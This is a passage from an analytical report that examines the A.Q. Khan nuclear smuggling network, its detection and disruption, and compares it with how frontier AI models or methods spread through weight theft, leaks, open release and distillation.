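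Iraq is a rough comparison because it began a secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987, the year of Iran's first purchase, but did not buy from Khan. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, the Iraqi programme floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped, and Iraq then built a modified version of an old URENCO design. War ended the programme in 1991. Iran, which had drawings and parts from the same European family of machines, first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge at Natanz in June 2003, although it had tested equipment in a workshop earlier.

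A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and Iraq never made bomb material with its centrifuges. But the contrast fits Kroenig's account of Israel and Pakistan, where the supplier's engineers came with the equipment. Tacit knowledge seems to have spread through people and hardly at all through documents. A copied AI model might be easier to use than a crate of centrifuge parts, though the recipient would still need chips and people able to run them.

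Montgomery also argues that the network made its buyers easier to expose. They all used the same kinds of parts, so an intelligence agency that recognised an order for one programme knew what to look for in the others. The network's collapse exposed its customers' plans as well as Pakistan's. Montgomery adds that knowledge of the machines helped to sabotage Iran's enrichment, including through Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Most of Libya's equipment had gone to the United States by then, as Physics Today reports, so American specialists had examples of the type of centrifuge Iran was running.

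This part of the argument depends heavily on when the transfers were exposed or stopped. Albright and Hinderstein were most disturbed by how poorly the nonproliferation system had done at exposing and stopping the network. Iran had received its main deliveries by 1996, and exposing the network years later did not undo them. Braun and Chyba are similarly mixed in their verdict on North Korea. The controls worked as intended when the authorities stopped its tube order, but the country had already made substantial technical progress.

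Montgomery also discusses artificial intelligence in his essay, but only as a tool that could help states build nuclear weapons or help inspectors find them. He makes no claim about how AI models spread.

### Could the buyers have built centrifuges on their own?

The claim that Khan slowed his customers down depends on an estimate of how fast they would have progressed alone. Montgomery takes his estimate from Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), a study of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the US State Department, argues that nearly any state can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

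Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering and manufacturing tools surpassed what a centrifuge requires. A state still has to know how to run a research and development programme. Kemp said that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions.

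The simplest centrifuges are "subcritical", which means they spin below the speed at which the rotor starts to vibrate dangerously. They are easier to build, but each one enriches less. Khan brought back plans for a "supercritical" machine, which has to pass through that speed without breaking. According to Montgomery, Pakistan had been planning a subcritical centrifuge and had to redo its enrichment plans when it switched. He cites Kemp's estimate that the design Pakistan eventually used took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed subcritical machines by themselves.

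The six-year figure is much longer than the roughly 28 months between Khan's return in December 1975 and Pakistan's first enrichment, most likely because the two figures measure different things. Six years from Khan's return comes to the end of 1981, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes his later claim that the plant was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982. On this reading, Pakistan had a machine that could enrich a little uranium in 1978 and one it could rely on for production three or four years later. The breakdowns in its early cascades support this reading.

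If that is right, the comparison is fair only if the two-year average also covers the time to a finished, reliable design. If it covers only the time to the first successful separation, Pakistan's equivalent figure would be a little over two years, and most of the delay would disappear. Pakistan would also have had to build more centrifuges of a simpler design to get the same output, so a shorter design phase would not necessarily have meant an earlier bomb.

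The average may also make Pakistan's alternative look faster than it would have been. The countries that developed centrifuges independently include Italy and Sweden, whose engineers had far more industry to draw on. The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb* describes Pakistan as a poor country with little technical infrastructure that had made almost no nuclear progress before Khan came home. That description may be unfair to the people who had planned the simpler machine, but it is a reason to doubt that they would have finished it in two years. Khan also brought a list of suppliers, which could have been useful even if the drawings were bad.

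Kemp's history also casts some doubt on Kroenig's finding. If the technical barrier fell in the 1970s and 1980s, help from abroad should matter less after that, and two of Kroenig's three successful recipients, China and Israel, got their bombs in the 1960s. But Kroenig's own figures support Kemp and Montgomery's view that the recipient matters. He measured industrial capacity by whether a country made its own steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity. States that met both conditions had about 31 times the risk of acquiring a weapon, a larger effect than foreign assistance had.

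### What would each buyer have done without Khan?

Libya is the easiest case to judge. It had turned Khan down in 1984 because it lacked trained people and industry, and there is little reason to think it would have developed a centrifuge alone. Its programme would barely have existed without his later sales, so they can hardly have slowed it. They left Libya with a bomb design and crates of parts but no working plant. Even if every shipment had arrived, the Libyans would still have had to learn to run thousands of centrifuges.

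Libya may not have wanted a bomb very much. Montgomery suggests that the programme was at least partly a bargaining chip, and Braun and Chyba set its end in the context of years of negotiations over sanctions. Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's leader, approached Britain in March 2003, seven months before the centrifuge parts were seized on the BBC China. If Libya wanted a bargaining chip, its purchases had some value even though the equipment never enriched any uranium.

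Iran is harder to judge because the answer depends on the date. In August 2003, 16 years after its first purchase, Iran was testing a cascade of ten centrifuges at Natanz. Braun and Chyba repeat a report that the deliveries had allowed Iran to assemble 500 working P-1s by 1995. That is hard to reconcile with how little was running at Natanz eight years later, so the figure is more probably the number of machines for which Iran had parts.

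Outsiders then predicted an Iranian weapon too early. In a May 2003 document, the French government judged that Iran could develop nuclear weapons within a few years, and a 2007 US intelligence estimate, cited by Kroenig, put the earliest date at 2009. Technical difficulty explains only part of the error. According to The Dispatch (2021), Iran had planned to build an initial five bombs by 2003 but then decided against it.

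Iran's enrichment capability still kept growing. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, as of May 2025 the main plant at Natanz was running 36 cascades of IR-1 centrifuges, Iran's version of the P-1, and 46 cascades of more powerful machines. Iran had also been enriching some uranium to 60 per cent since 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites in June 2025, so these figures describe the programme before the attacks.

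Braun and Chyba call this pattern "latent proliferation". A country stays inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or appears to, while it builds up what it would need for a bomb. Capability is a better measure of a transfer than finished weapons, because Khan sold Iran the means to make bomb material and Iran eventually used them. Counting only finished weapons would make the sales a failure. Governments spent more than twenty years on sanctions, sabotage, negotiations and finally air strikes to contain that capability, which is hard to call a success for nonproliferation, even if the early years went badly for Iran.

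It is unclear whether Iran would have progressed faster alone. Kemp's evidence suggests that it could have built its own simple centrifuge, but Iran was at war with Iraq in 1987, and it chose to buy. Montgomery himself says that the buyers sought shortcuts because they lacked confidence in their own industry. Such countries would probably have been slow anyway, so their slow progress after buying from Khan is weak evidence that the purchase held them back.

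Kroenig's results have a similar problem, but in the other direction. He found elsewhere that governments tend to give sensitive help to states with which they share an enemy. Such states have strong reasons to want a bomb and might have persisted without help. Matching them with countries of similar wealth and rivalries removes some of this bias, but none of his variables measures how much money and effort a government was willing to spend. His estimate is therefore probably too high, while Montgomery probably blames the transfers in the Khan cases for some delays that the buyers would have suffered anyway.

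North Korea did not need Khan for its first bomb. Braun and Chyba report published CIA estimates that it had extracted enough plutonium for at least two weapons before the 1994 freeze. Khan reportedly told Pakistani investigators that the North Koreans showed him what he believed to be three nuclear warheads when he visited in 1999. Montgomery concludes that the network did not materially speed up the first test, and he is right as far as direct help is concerned.

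The centrifuges may still have brought the test forward indirectly. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. The 1994 agreement fell apart, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. It restarted its reactor in March 2003, and by January 2004 it said it had reprocessed all 8,000 fuel rods stored under the agreement. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps six more warheads. The order of events suggests that Khan's sale helped cause the dispute that ended the freeze on plutonium, but North Korea might have abandoned the agreement over something else.

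North Korea also made better use of the technology than the other buyers. It based its programme on the P-2 instead of the weaker P-1 and, according to Montgomery, was probably making its own parts by 2009. Personal contact may be part of the reason. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* repeats Khan's account that North Korean missile specialists came to Pakistan in 1993 and 1994 to train Pakistani engineers, in workshops also used for centrifuge work. Khan gave this account after his exposure, when he had his own conduct to defend, but it would explain how the North Koreans gained experience that Libya and Iran lacked.

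North Korea's benefit from the transfers came after its first test. Open Nuclear Network (2026) describes the country's six tests over eleven years as a compressed progression from early devices to a claimed thermonuclear one, and attributes it to a "late-mover advantage". It considers it technically plausible that North Korea made early use of composite cores, which combine plutonium with highly enriched uranium. The Dispatch credits the enrichment programme with making higher-yield weapons possible. Montgomery, too, accepts that the centrifuges enlarged North Korea's stockpile, an effect that Kroenig's study could not detect because it measures only whether a state acquires its first weapon.

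## How long did the network run before it was detected and stopped?

Dutch officials had doubts about Khan by 1975, and his network was still delivering goods in late 2003. For most of that time, at least one Western government knew part of what he was doing. The delay therefore depends on whether we count to the first suspicion, to a good understanding of the network, or to a serious attempt to stop it.

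| Activity | Began | First suspected | Understood | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying at URENCO | 1974 | 1975 or earlier | 1979 | 1975 (Khan moved to other work), 1983 (trial) |
| Pakistan's enrichment programme | 1975 | 1977 | 1978–79 | 1978–79 |
| Sales to Iran | 1987 | 1989 or early 1990s | 2003 | 2003 |
| Sales to Libya | 1991 | Early 2000 | 2002 | October 2003 |
| Transfers to North Korea | About 1997 | Late 1990s | 2002, in part | October 2002 |

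Most of these dates are approximate because intelligence services seldom publish what they knew and when, but the delays clearly came at different stages for Iran and Libya. The CIA may have learned of the Iranian sale within two years, but governments took about 14 more to act on it. With Libya, about nine years passed before anyone became suspicious, and governments acted less than four years later.

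### Dutch suspicions

Accounts differ on when Khan first came under suspicion. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began monitoring him soon after he joined FDO in 1972, because he was asking about technical matters outside his work. The British file summarised in *Part 1* mentions no grounds for suspicion before 1975 and indicates that the seriousness of the case became clear only in 1979. Both could be right if the Dutch service kept its early concerns from its URENCO partners. Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO whom Khan had asked for pictures of centrifuges, says he warned his superiors in 1975. According to Breivik and Toft, he also says Dutch officials told him not to take his suspicions to the media.

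The Dutch did not arrest Khan. Ruud Lubbers, who was economy minister in 1975 and later became prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked them not to in 1975 and again in 1986, according to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* quotes him describing the American position as "Let him go, we will follow him". Rediff reported that the US State Department declined to comment.

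Lubbers was well placed to know, but he was speaking thirty years later about a failure that embarrassed his own country. Laufer also reports two American requests but places them in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Breivik and Toft cite European and American intelligence officials who said the CIA wanted Khan left free to travel in the 1980s so it could study his methods and contacts. The CIA therefore probably made some such request, though the 1975 date is less certain.

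A Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. He appealed, arguing that he had never received a proper summons. The conviction was overturned in 1985, and prosecutors did not try him again.

### Kahuta and the war in Afghanistan

Pakistan's purchases revealed its enrichment programme. In 1977 British authorities found that Pakistan had bought inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, from Emerson Electric and was trying to buy more, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023). Britain formally protested about the inverters in November 1978. A Wilson Center publication on the declassified documents suggests this was "too little, too late". The following month, the CIA warned that Pakistan might obtain the main parts it still lacked. By then Kahuta had been enriching small amounts of uranium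 for eight months.

In April 1979, after learning of the plant, the United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan. It had worked with the Dutch, British and West Germans since 1960 to keep centrifuge technology secret (Burr, 2019, *Maintain Impediments*), but Khan had defeated that arrangement. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington waived the sanctions from 1981 to 1989 because it needed Pakistan to get help to the Afghan resistance.

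American officials had information about Pakistan's nuclear program during those years. In the early summer of 1981, State Department analysts thought Pakistan could probably already build a workable device, though it was unlikely to have enough material for a test until 1983. Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes how senior officials obscured Pakistan's nuclear activities so that aid could continue, while complaining to one another about the country's lies and broken assurances. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, cites an American arms control official who said that the State Department may have influenced the trial of a Pakistani accused of smuggling, for fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan.

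From 1985, US law allowed most aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear device. Presidents certified this every year until 1990, when George H.W. Bush refused. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before. The timing suggests that the Soviet withdrawal influenced his decision more than the evidence against Pakistan did, though that evidence may also have grown stronger by then.

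### The missed turn to exports

Laufer writes that Western intelligence "completely missed" Khan's change from importer to exporter in the mid-1980s. But according to Breivik and Toft, the services reportedly noticed his doubled orders for components and could not explain them, because they assumed that he worked only for Pakistan. Authorities also knew most of the middlemen of the 1990s, having already investigated or convicted them in the 1980s for supplying the Pakistani programme.

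According to The New World's *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*, the CIA had learned of the 1987 sale to Iran by 1989, but its analysts thought the sale was a one-off or had led nowhere. Iran's new nuclear contacts with Russia in the 1990s seemed to confirm this. Greg Treverton, who co-wrote the article, later chaired the US National Intelligence Council, so the claim is worth taking seriously. However, the article cites no document for it and gives the wrong month for Khan's departure from the Netherlands. Albright and Hinderstein date the first Western suspicions to the early 1990s. Either way, the suspicions came before the larger deliveries of 1994 to 1996.

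A more direct warning reportedly came from Pakistan. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, says Pakistan's army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if American support proved inadequate. Beg calls this a lie, but Robert Oakley, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, says Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding with Iran to trade nuclear help for oil and conventional weapons. Breivik and Toft report that Rowen's information apparently never reached the Clinton administration. They also cite Albright's claim that American intelligence believed Iran had received drawings but lacked enough proof to win political support for action. The United States had also just suspended military aid to Pakistan, so it probably had less leverage than in earlier years, when it had chosen not to use it.

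Serious pressure over Iran came only after an Iranian opposition group exposed the Natanz plant in August 2002. In September 2003 the IAEA's board asked all countries to help explain where Iran's centrifuge programme had got its goods. Albright and Hinderstein read the request as directed at Pakistan.

In the North Korean case, American satellites photographed missile parts going into a Pakistani cargo plane near Pyongyang in the summer of 2001. Analysts assumed that Pakistan was paying for them with nuclear technology, but here too they had no hard evidence, Laufer notes. The United States did not confront North Korea about enrichment until October 2002.

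### Watching from the inside, 2000 to 2003

British intelligence had only scattered clues about Khan's sales until early 2000, when new information showed that he was at the centre of an international network. In April the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, noted that enrichment equipment was going to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By September it was reporting that the network was expanding to mass-produce components. By July 2002 it had concluded that the network was central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

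The Americans had made similar progress. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of the Robb–Silberman report (2005), an official inquiry into American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, says that information uncovered by 2000 showed the network was shipping centrifuges to Libya. The CIA and Britain's MI6 recruited informants among Khan's associates, listened to his calls and followed his money. A CIA official later said, "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms".

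The two governments then waited more than three years before seizing a shipment. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, later wrote in his memoirs that acting on the first piece of evidence would have removed only the top of the network and let it grow back, so the agency had to trace the rest first (quoted in Tobey 2017, *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*). British officials also held off until early 2003, when they began to worry more about Libya's possible progress than about losing further intelligence.

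The bomb design and most of the equipment reached Libya while intelligence agencies were watching the network, so it is hard to accept Tobey's claim that they watched Khan too closely for him to do much damage. Collins and Frantz argue in *Fallout* that the CIA let the network run for far too long. In the agency's defence, an early seizure might have stopped one shipment and left the factories in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa unidentified. Waiting was a reasonable risk for equipment, which inspectors could collect later, but a poor one for a design that anyone along the route could copy.

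Analysts also struggled to judge how dangerous Libya was. Before 1999 they generally regarded it as, in the words of *Case Study*, an "inept bungler". A 1999 estimate gave 2015 as the earliest date for a Libyan weapon, and a 2001 estimate moved this to 2007, which inspections later showed was unrealistic. The inquiry blames a habit of treating purchases as capabilities. The CIA had good information on what Libya was buying but much less on whether Libyan engineers could make it work.

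Secrecy made the evidence harder to use. In spring 2003 the State Department announced sanctions on Khan's laboratory over missile deals but said it had too little evidence to impose them over nuclear deals. By then the CIA had been inside the network for about three years. The CIA's director, George Tenet, wrote that he often briefed only the president on the operation, and he did not tell the secretary of state, Colin Powell, about the secret talks with Libya until September. The government as a whole probably had enough evidence, but the State Department either had not seen it or could not cite it without exposing informants.

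Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory in March 2001 and later admitted that suspicions of proliferation were a critical factor. Other Pakistani officials said the reason was corruption. Musharraf says that the Americans gave him no evidence of nuclear sales until autumn 2003. The removal came too late to stop the trade, because Khan could run it through his associates in Dubai.

### The seizure of the BBC China

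On 25 September 2003 Tenet met Musharraf in a New York hotel and showed him Pakistani centrifuge drawings that the CIA had stolen from Khan. The BBC China, a German ship on its way from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on 3 October, according to Tobey, or 4 October, according to RUSI. The authorities removed five containers of centrifuge parts, which the ship's papers listed as "used machine parts".

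The governments kept the seizure secret at first but immediately used it in private. RUSI explains that the cargo gave them physical proof of Khan's trade and let them show how much they knew without revealing all their sources. Libya had been discussing its weapons programmes with Britain and the United States since March but had refused to let anyone verify its claims. On 7 October a British intelligence officer told the Libyans about the ship, and they agreed to a visit by technical experts later that month.

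The Libyans still held back information during that visit, and admitted to the weapons programme, the uranium gas and the bomb design only during a second visit in December, after the visitors' governments had shown them more evidence. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons. *Case Study* calls the seizure a critical factor in Libya's decision to open its programmes. Since the talks were already under way, the seizure probably did more to force full disclosure than to start Libya towards it.

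American officials later disagreed about what deserved credit for the seizure. Condoleezza Rice credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new arrangement for governments to cooperate in stopping illicit cargoes. Tenet wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with it. Tobey thinks the seizure would almost certainly have happened without the initiative but was easier because Germany and Italy both belonged to it.

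Musharraf still hesitated to arrest Khan, a national hero. In early 2004 Powell told him by telephone that the United States would publish what it knew within weeks, and Pakistan then detained Khan. Yourish and D'Souza report in *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* that Khan confessed on television on 4 February to supplying Iran, Libya and North Korea, and that Musharraf pardoned him shortly afterwards. Pakistan kept him under house arrest and refused to let foreign investigators question him in person. The IAEA could submit written questions, but some reportedly went unanswered. In 2008 Khan said he had not confessed of his own free will.

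### What governments recovered

In January 2004 an American and British team flew the uranium hexafluoride and the most important centrifuge parts out of Libya. The bulkier equipment left by ship in March, including a uranium conversion plant, machine tools and 38 tons of the steel used for P-2 rotors. Libya had never finished a centrifuge cascade. According to the IAEA, Libya had begun installing small cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, then moved the equipment in April 2002 for security reasons.

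Albright and Hinderstein estimate that Libya could have assembled the full plant in four or five years if the network had survived. Detection therefore came too late to prevent the transfers to Libya but early enough to prevent a Libyan bomb. It came too late to remove Iran's capability, as happened in Libya, because Iran already had a plant at Natanz and workshops that could make centrifuge components, and it was unwilling to give them up.

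The investigations also exposed many of the suppliers. By early 2006 the IAEA had identified 30 companies in 30 countries, and by 2007 prosecutors in eight countries had charged about fifteen people. Sentences in completed trials ranged from fines to seven years in prison. Pakistan questioned many people but prosecuted none. Some governments did not share what they knew, and Albright and Hinderstein found prosecutors who were unaware of evidence uncovered abroad about their own citizens.

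Export controls became stricter on paper. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to make it a crime for private groups to spread weapons of mass destruction, and to enforce effective export controls. The resolution addressed a gap, since Malaysian police had said their country had no duty to check exports even of purely nuclear items.

Even the recovery of physical goods was incomplete. One container of P-2 parts stayed aboard the BBC China and reached Libya in March 2004. Libya reported the container and warned that other orders might still arrive, but it was less open about chemical weapons. After Qaddafi's fall in 2011, the new government found several hundred shells or bombs filled with mustard agent that he had hidden from the inspectors.

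### Copies that nobody could count

The biggest gap concerned weapon designs stored on computers. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the files included plans for smaller and more advanced warheads than the old Chinese design found in Libya. When an IAEA official told Pakistani officials about the plans, they realised that the plans must have come from their own arsenal.

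The Swiss government had the files destroyed, which got rid of one set but weakened the case against the Tinners, who could now claim the lost documents would have cleared them. Investigators reportedly found the electronic design on other computers linked to the network, in Bangkok and several other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received it. By 2008 nobody had established whether Iran, North Korea or anyone else had received it.

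Inspectors could check Libya's centrifuge parts against factory and shipping records, but there were no such records for copies of a file. The Tinners had been CIA informants, most likely since 2003, and had handed over centrifuge components, but they apparently never mentioned the warhead designs. The US government learned of the designs from the IAEA and asked the Swiss for the files in the spring of 2006, more than two years after Khan's confession.

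## How can a trained model, or the method for making it, reach a second developer?

The Tinners' warhead plans could spread unseen because copying a file leaves the original where it was. An AI model's weights are files too, but someone must first steal or leak them, or the developer must publish them. Without the weights, a rival can still train its own model on the first model's answers, or learn the first developer's method and repeat it.

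| Route | What moves | What stays behind | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of weights | The complete model | Training data, most of the methods | Two leaks, in 2023 and 2024; no known theft from a frontier developer |
| Open release | The complete model, often with a description | Training data, some of the methods | Common, including models close to the frontier |
| Distillation | Selected abilities | The weights, probably the safeguards | Detailed accusations, which China rejects |
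| Movement of methods | The ability to build further models | The model itself, data, compute | Many published papers; secret transfers are hard to see |

### Theft and leaks of weights

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit a second would move it in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the Chinese developer Moonshot reached a trillion weights with Kimi K2, and Alibaba has previewed a model with 2.4 trillion. At one byte per weight, Alibaba's model would take a little over five hours to move.

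Getting to the files is much harder than moving them. Copying them would be trivial for someone with "unthrottled access", according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), so a developer can restrict both access and speed. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists hardware that limits the rate of output among its defences against state attackers. If the hardware let out only one megabit a second, copying out the trillion-parameter model would take about 93 days, which would give the developer time to notice. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits very useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

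Someone who steals a model's weights gets almost everything the developer had. According to RAND, the thief would need only two more things, the computing power to run the model and its architecture (the layout of the network), which an expert might infer from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). It cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The thief would not get the training data, but the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

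RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted defences into five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with access |
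| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024 RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. That judgement is two and a half years old and doesn't show how secure any company is today. The experts also disagreed about the higher levels, with some believing level 3 measures would keep out any attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

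A covert AI success would attract level 5 attackers, because a government that suspected a rival of having a decisive AI system would make stealing it a top priority. But a secret project would be easier to defend than a company with millions of customers, partly because it could keep its model offline. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders cannot extract its weights. Nevo added that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct access to the full weights, so a project could limit that access to a small group. RAND's experts could not agree on how small the group would have to be, and some wanted it in the low tens.

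No theft of weights from a frontier developer appears to be publicly known, but weights have leaked. RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" involving one of the most capable models of its time. The first was a language model from Meta, whose weights appeared online in March 2023. The second, a model from the French company Mistral that performed nearly as well as GPT-4, leaked in January 2024. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In the terms used for Khan's network, these were onward transfers by people who had obtained the model legitimately, rather than break-ins, and the developers' own security could not have stopped them.

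Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours in 2026. In another lapse, OpenAI briefly let some paying users select unreleased models. Those users could question the models but did not get the weights.

The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A company still has its weights after someone copies them, so it may not notice the theft, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A state that has stolen a model has even more reason to say nothing. URENCO's partners didn't understand what Khan had taken in 1975 until 1979, and they found out largely because Pakistan had to buy parts. A thief of model weights who already had enough chips would need to buy much less.

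### Open release

People who download a published model can study how it works and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. They can also distill from it without asking for access. They usually lack the training data and part of the method.

Open release matters here because some open-weight models now come close to the best closed ones. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* places it within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, apparently on a widely used index of model performance, at a much lower cost per task. According to *July 2026 AI Releases* (Sankrityayan, 2026), the largest open-weight model published up to then became available for download that month. It was most likely K3. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, had taken the lead among open-weight models the month before, and Alibaba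 promised to publish its own large model.

RAND excludes published models from its study because guarding particular copies of them no longer has any value. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned of growing cyber risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the capabilities in question as already "loose, downloadable and impossible to recall." That is probably too sweeping, because the most capable models at the time were closed.

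Open-weight models also get less oversight. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can do this once people run the model on their own machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also reports researchers' view that China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

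Khan's laboratory also published papers on centrifuge design, but readers still had to build the machines, whereas a published model is ready to run. A government hiding a breach of an agreement would reveal the breach by publishing the model.

### Distillation

Distillation uses a stronger model to generate training data for another model. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who described the practice to a US Senate committee, explains that the volume of high-quality data is a major factor in how advanced a model becomes, so researchers look for ways to generate it automatically. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The controversy is about developers who distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

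Developers can train the weaker model to imitate the stronger model's answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They can also use the stronger model to set tasks for the weaker one or grade its attempts during reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Some distillers ask the stronger model to write out its reasoning step by step, so that their own model can imitate the reasoning as well as the answers.

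In distillation, a second developer trains its own model on the original model's outputs, so the weights never leave the original developer. The second developer captures only the abilities it thought to ask about, and it needs a reasonably capable model to start with. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop the company's own models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It gives no test results, but the argument is reasonable, because a distiller has no need to collect the original model's refusals as training data.

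Anthropic has also published the most detailed figures. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). All three concentrated on Claude's strongest areas, such as reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff.

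DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, made less than one per cent of these requests. MiniMax's campaign shows that distillation can begin almost as soon as a model is on sale. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still going on, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal of security law. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made that accusation. These sources are not fully independent, because the government learned at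 least part of what it knows from the companies. The companies also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, for example, supports export controls on chips and presents distillation as a reason to keep them.

### The American advisory of September 2026

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued the broadest accusation so far, a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable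 5 data to train Kimi K3.

Parts of the advisory cannot be right as written. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after that period. Neither model can have helped to train the original R1, which the agencies themselves say came out in early 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 later in 2025, which may explain some of the confusion. Or someone may have merged a list of every model DeepSeek had used with a narrower claim about R1 and V3.

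Oddly, the list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that Moonshot could have used without unauthorised access. For both companies, the agencies name models and skills but give no count of requests that an outsider could compare with the developers' records.

The advisory's criticism of DeepSeek's costs is only half convincing. The agencies call the company's well-known figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. It also cites analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The $5.6 million is a poor measure of what the model cost to develop, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

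These faults weaken the specific claims about R1 and V3 more than the general charge. Anthropic had already used its own traffic data to describe and quantify campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The case against Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI depends more on trusting the agencies, and the errors in the DeepSeek list are a reason to want further evidence.

### Could Moonshot have distilled Fable 5 in time?

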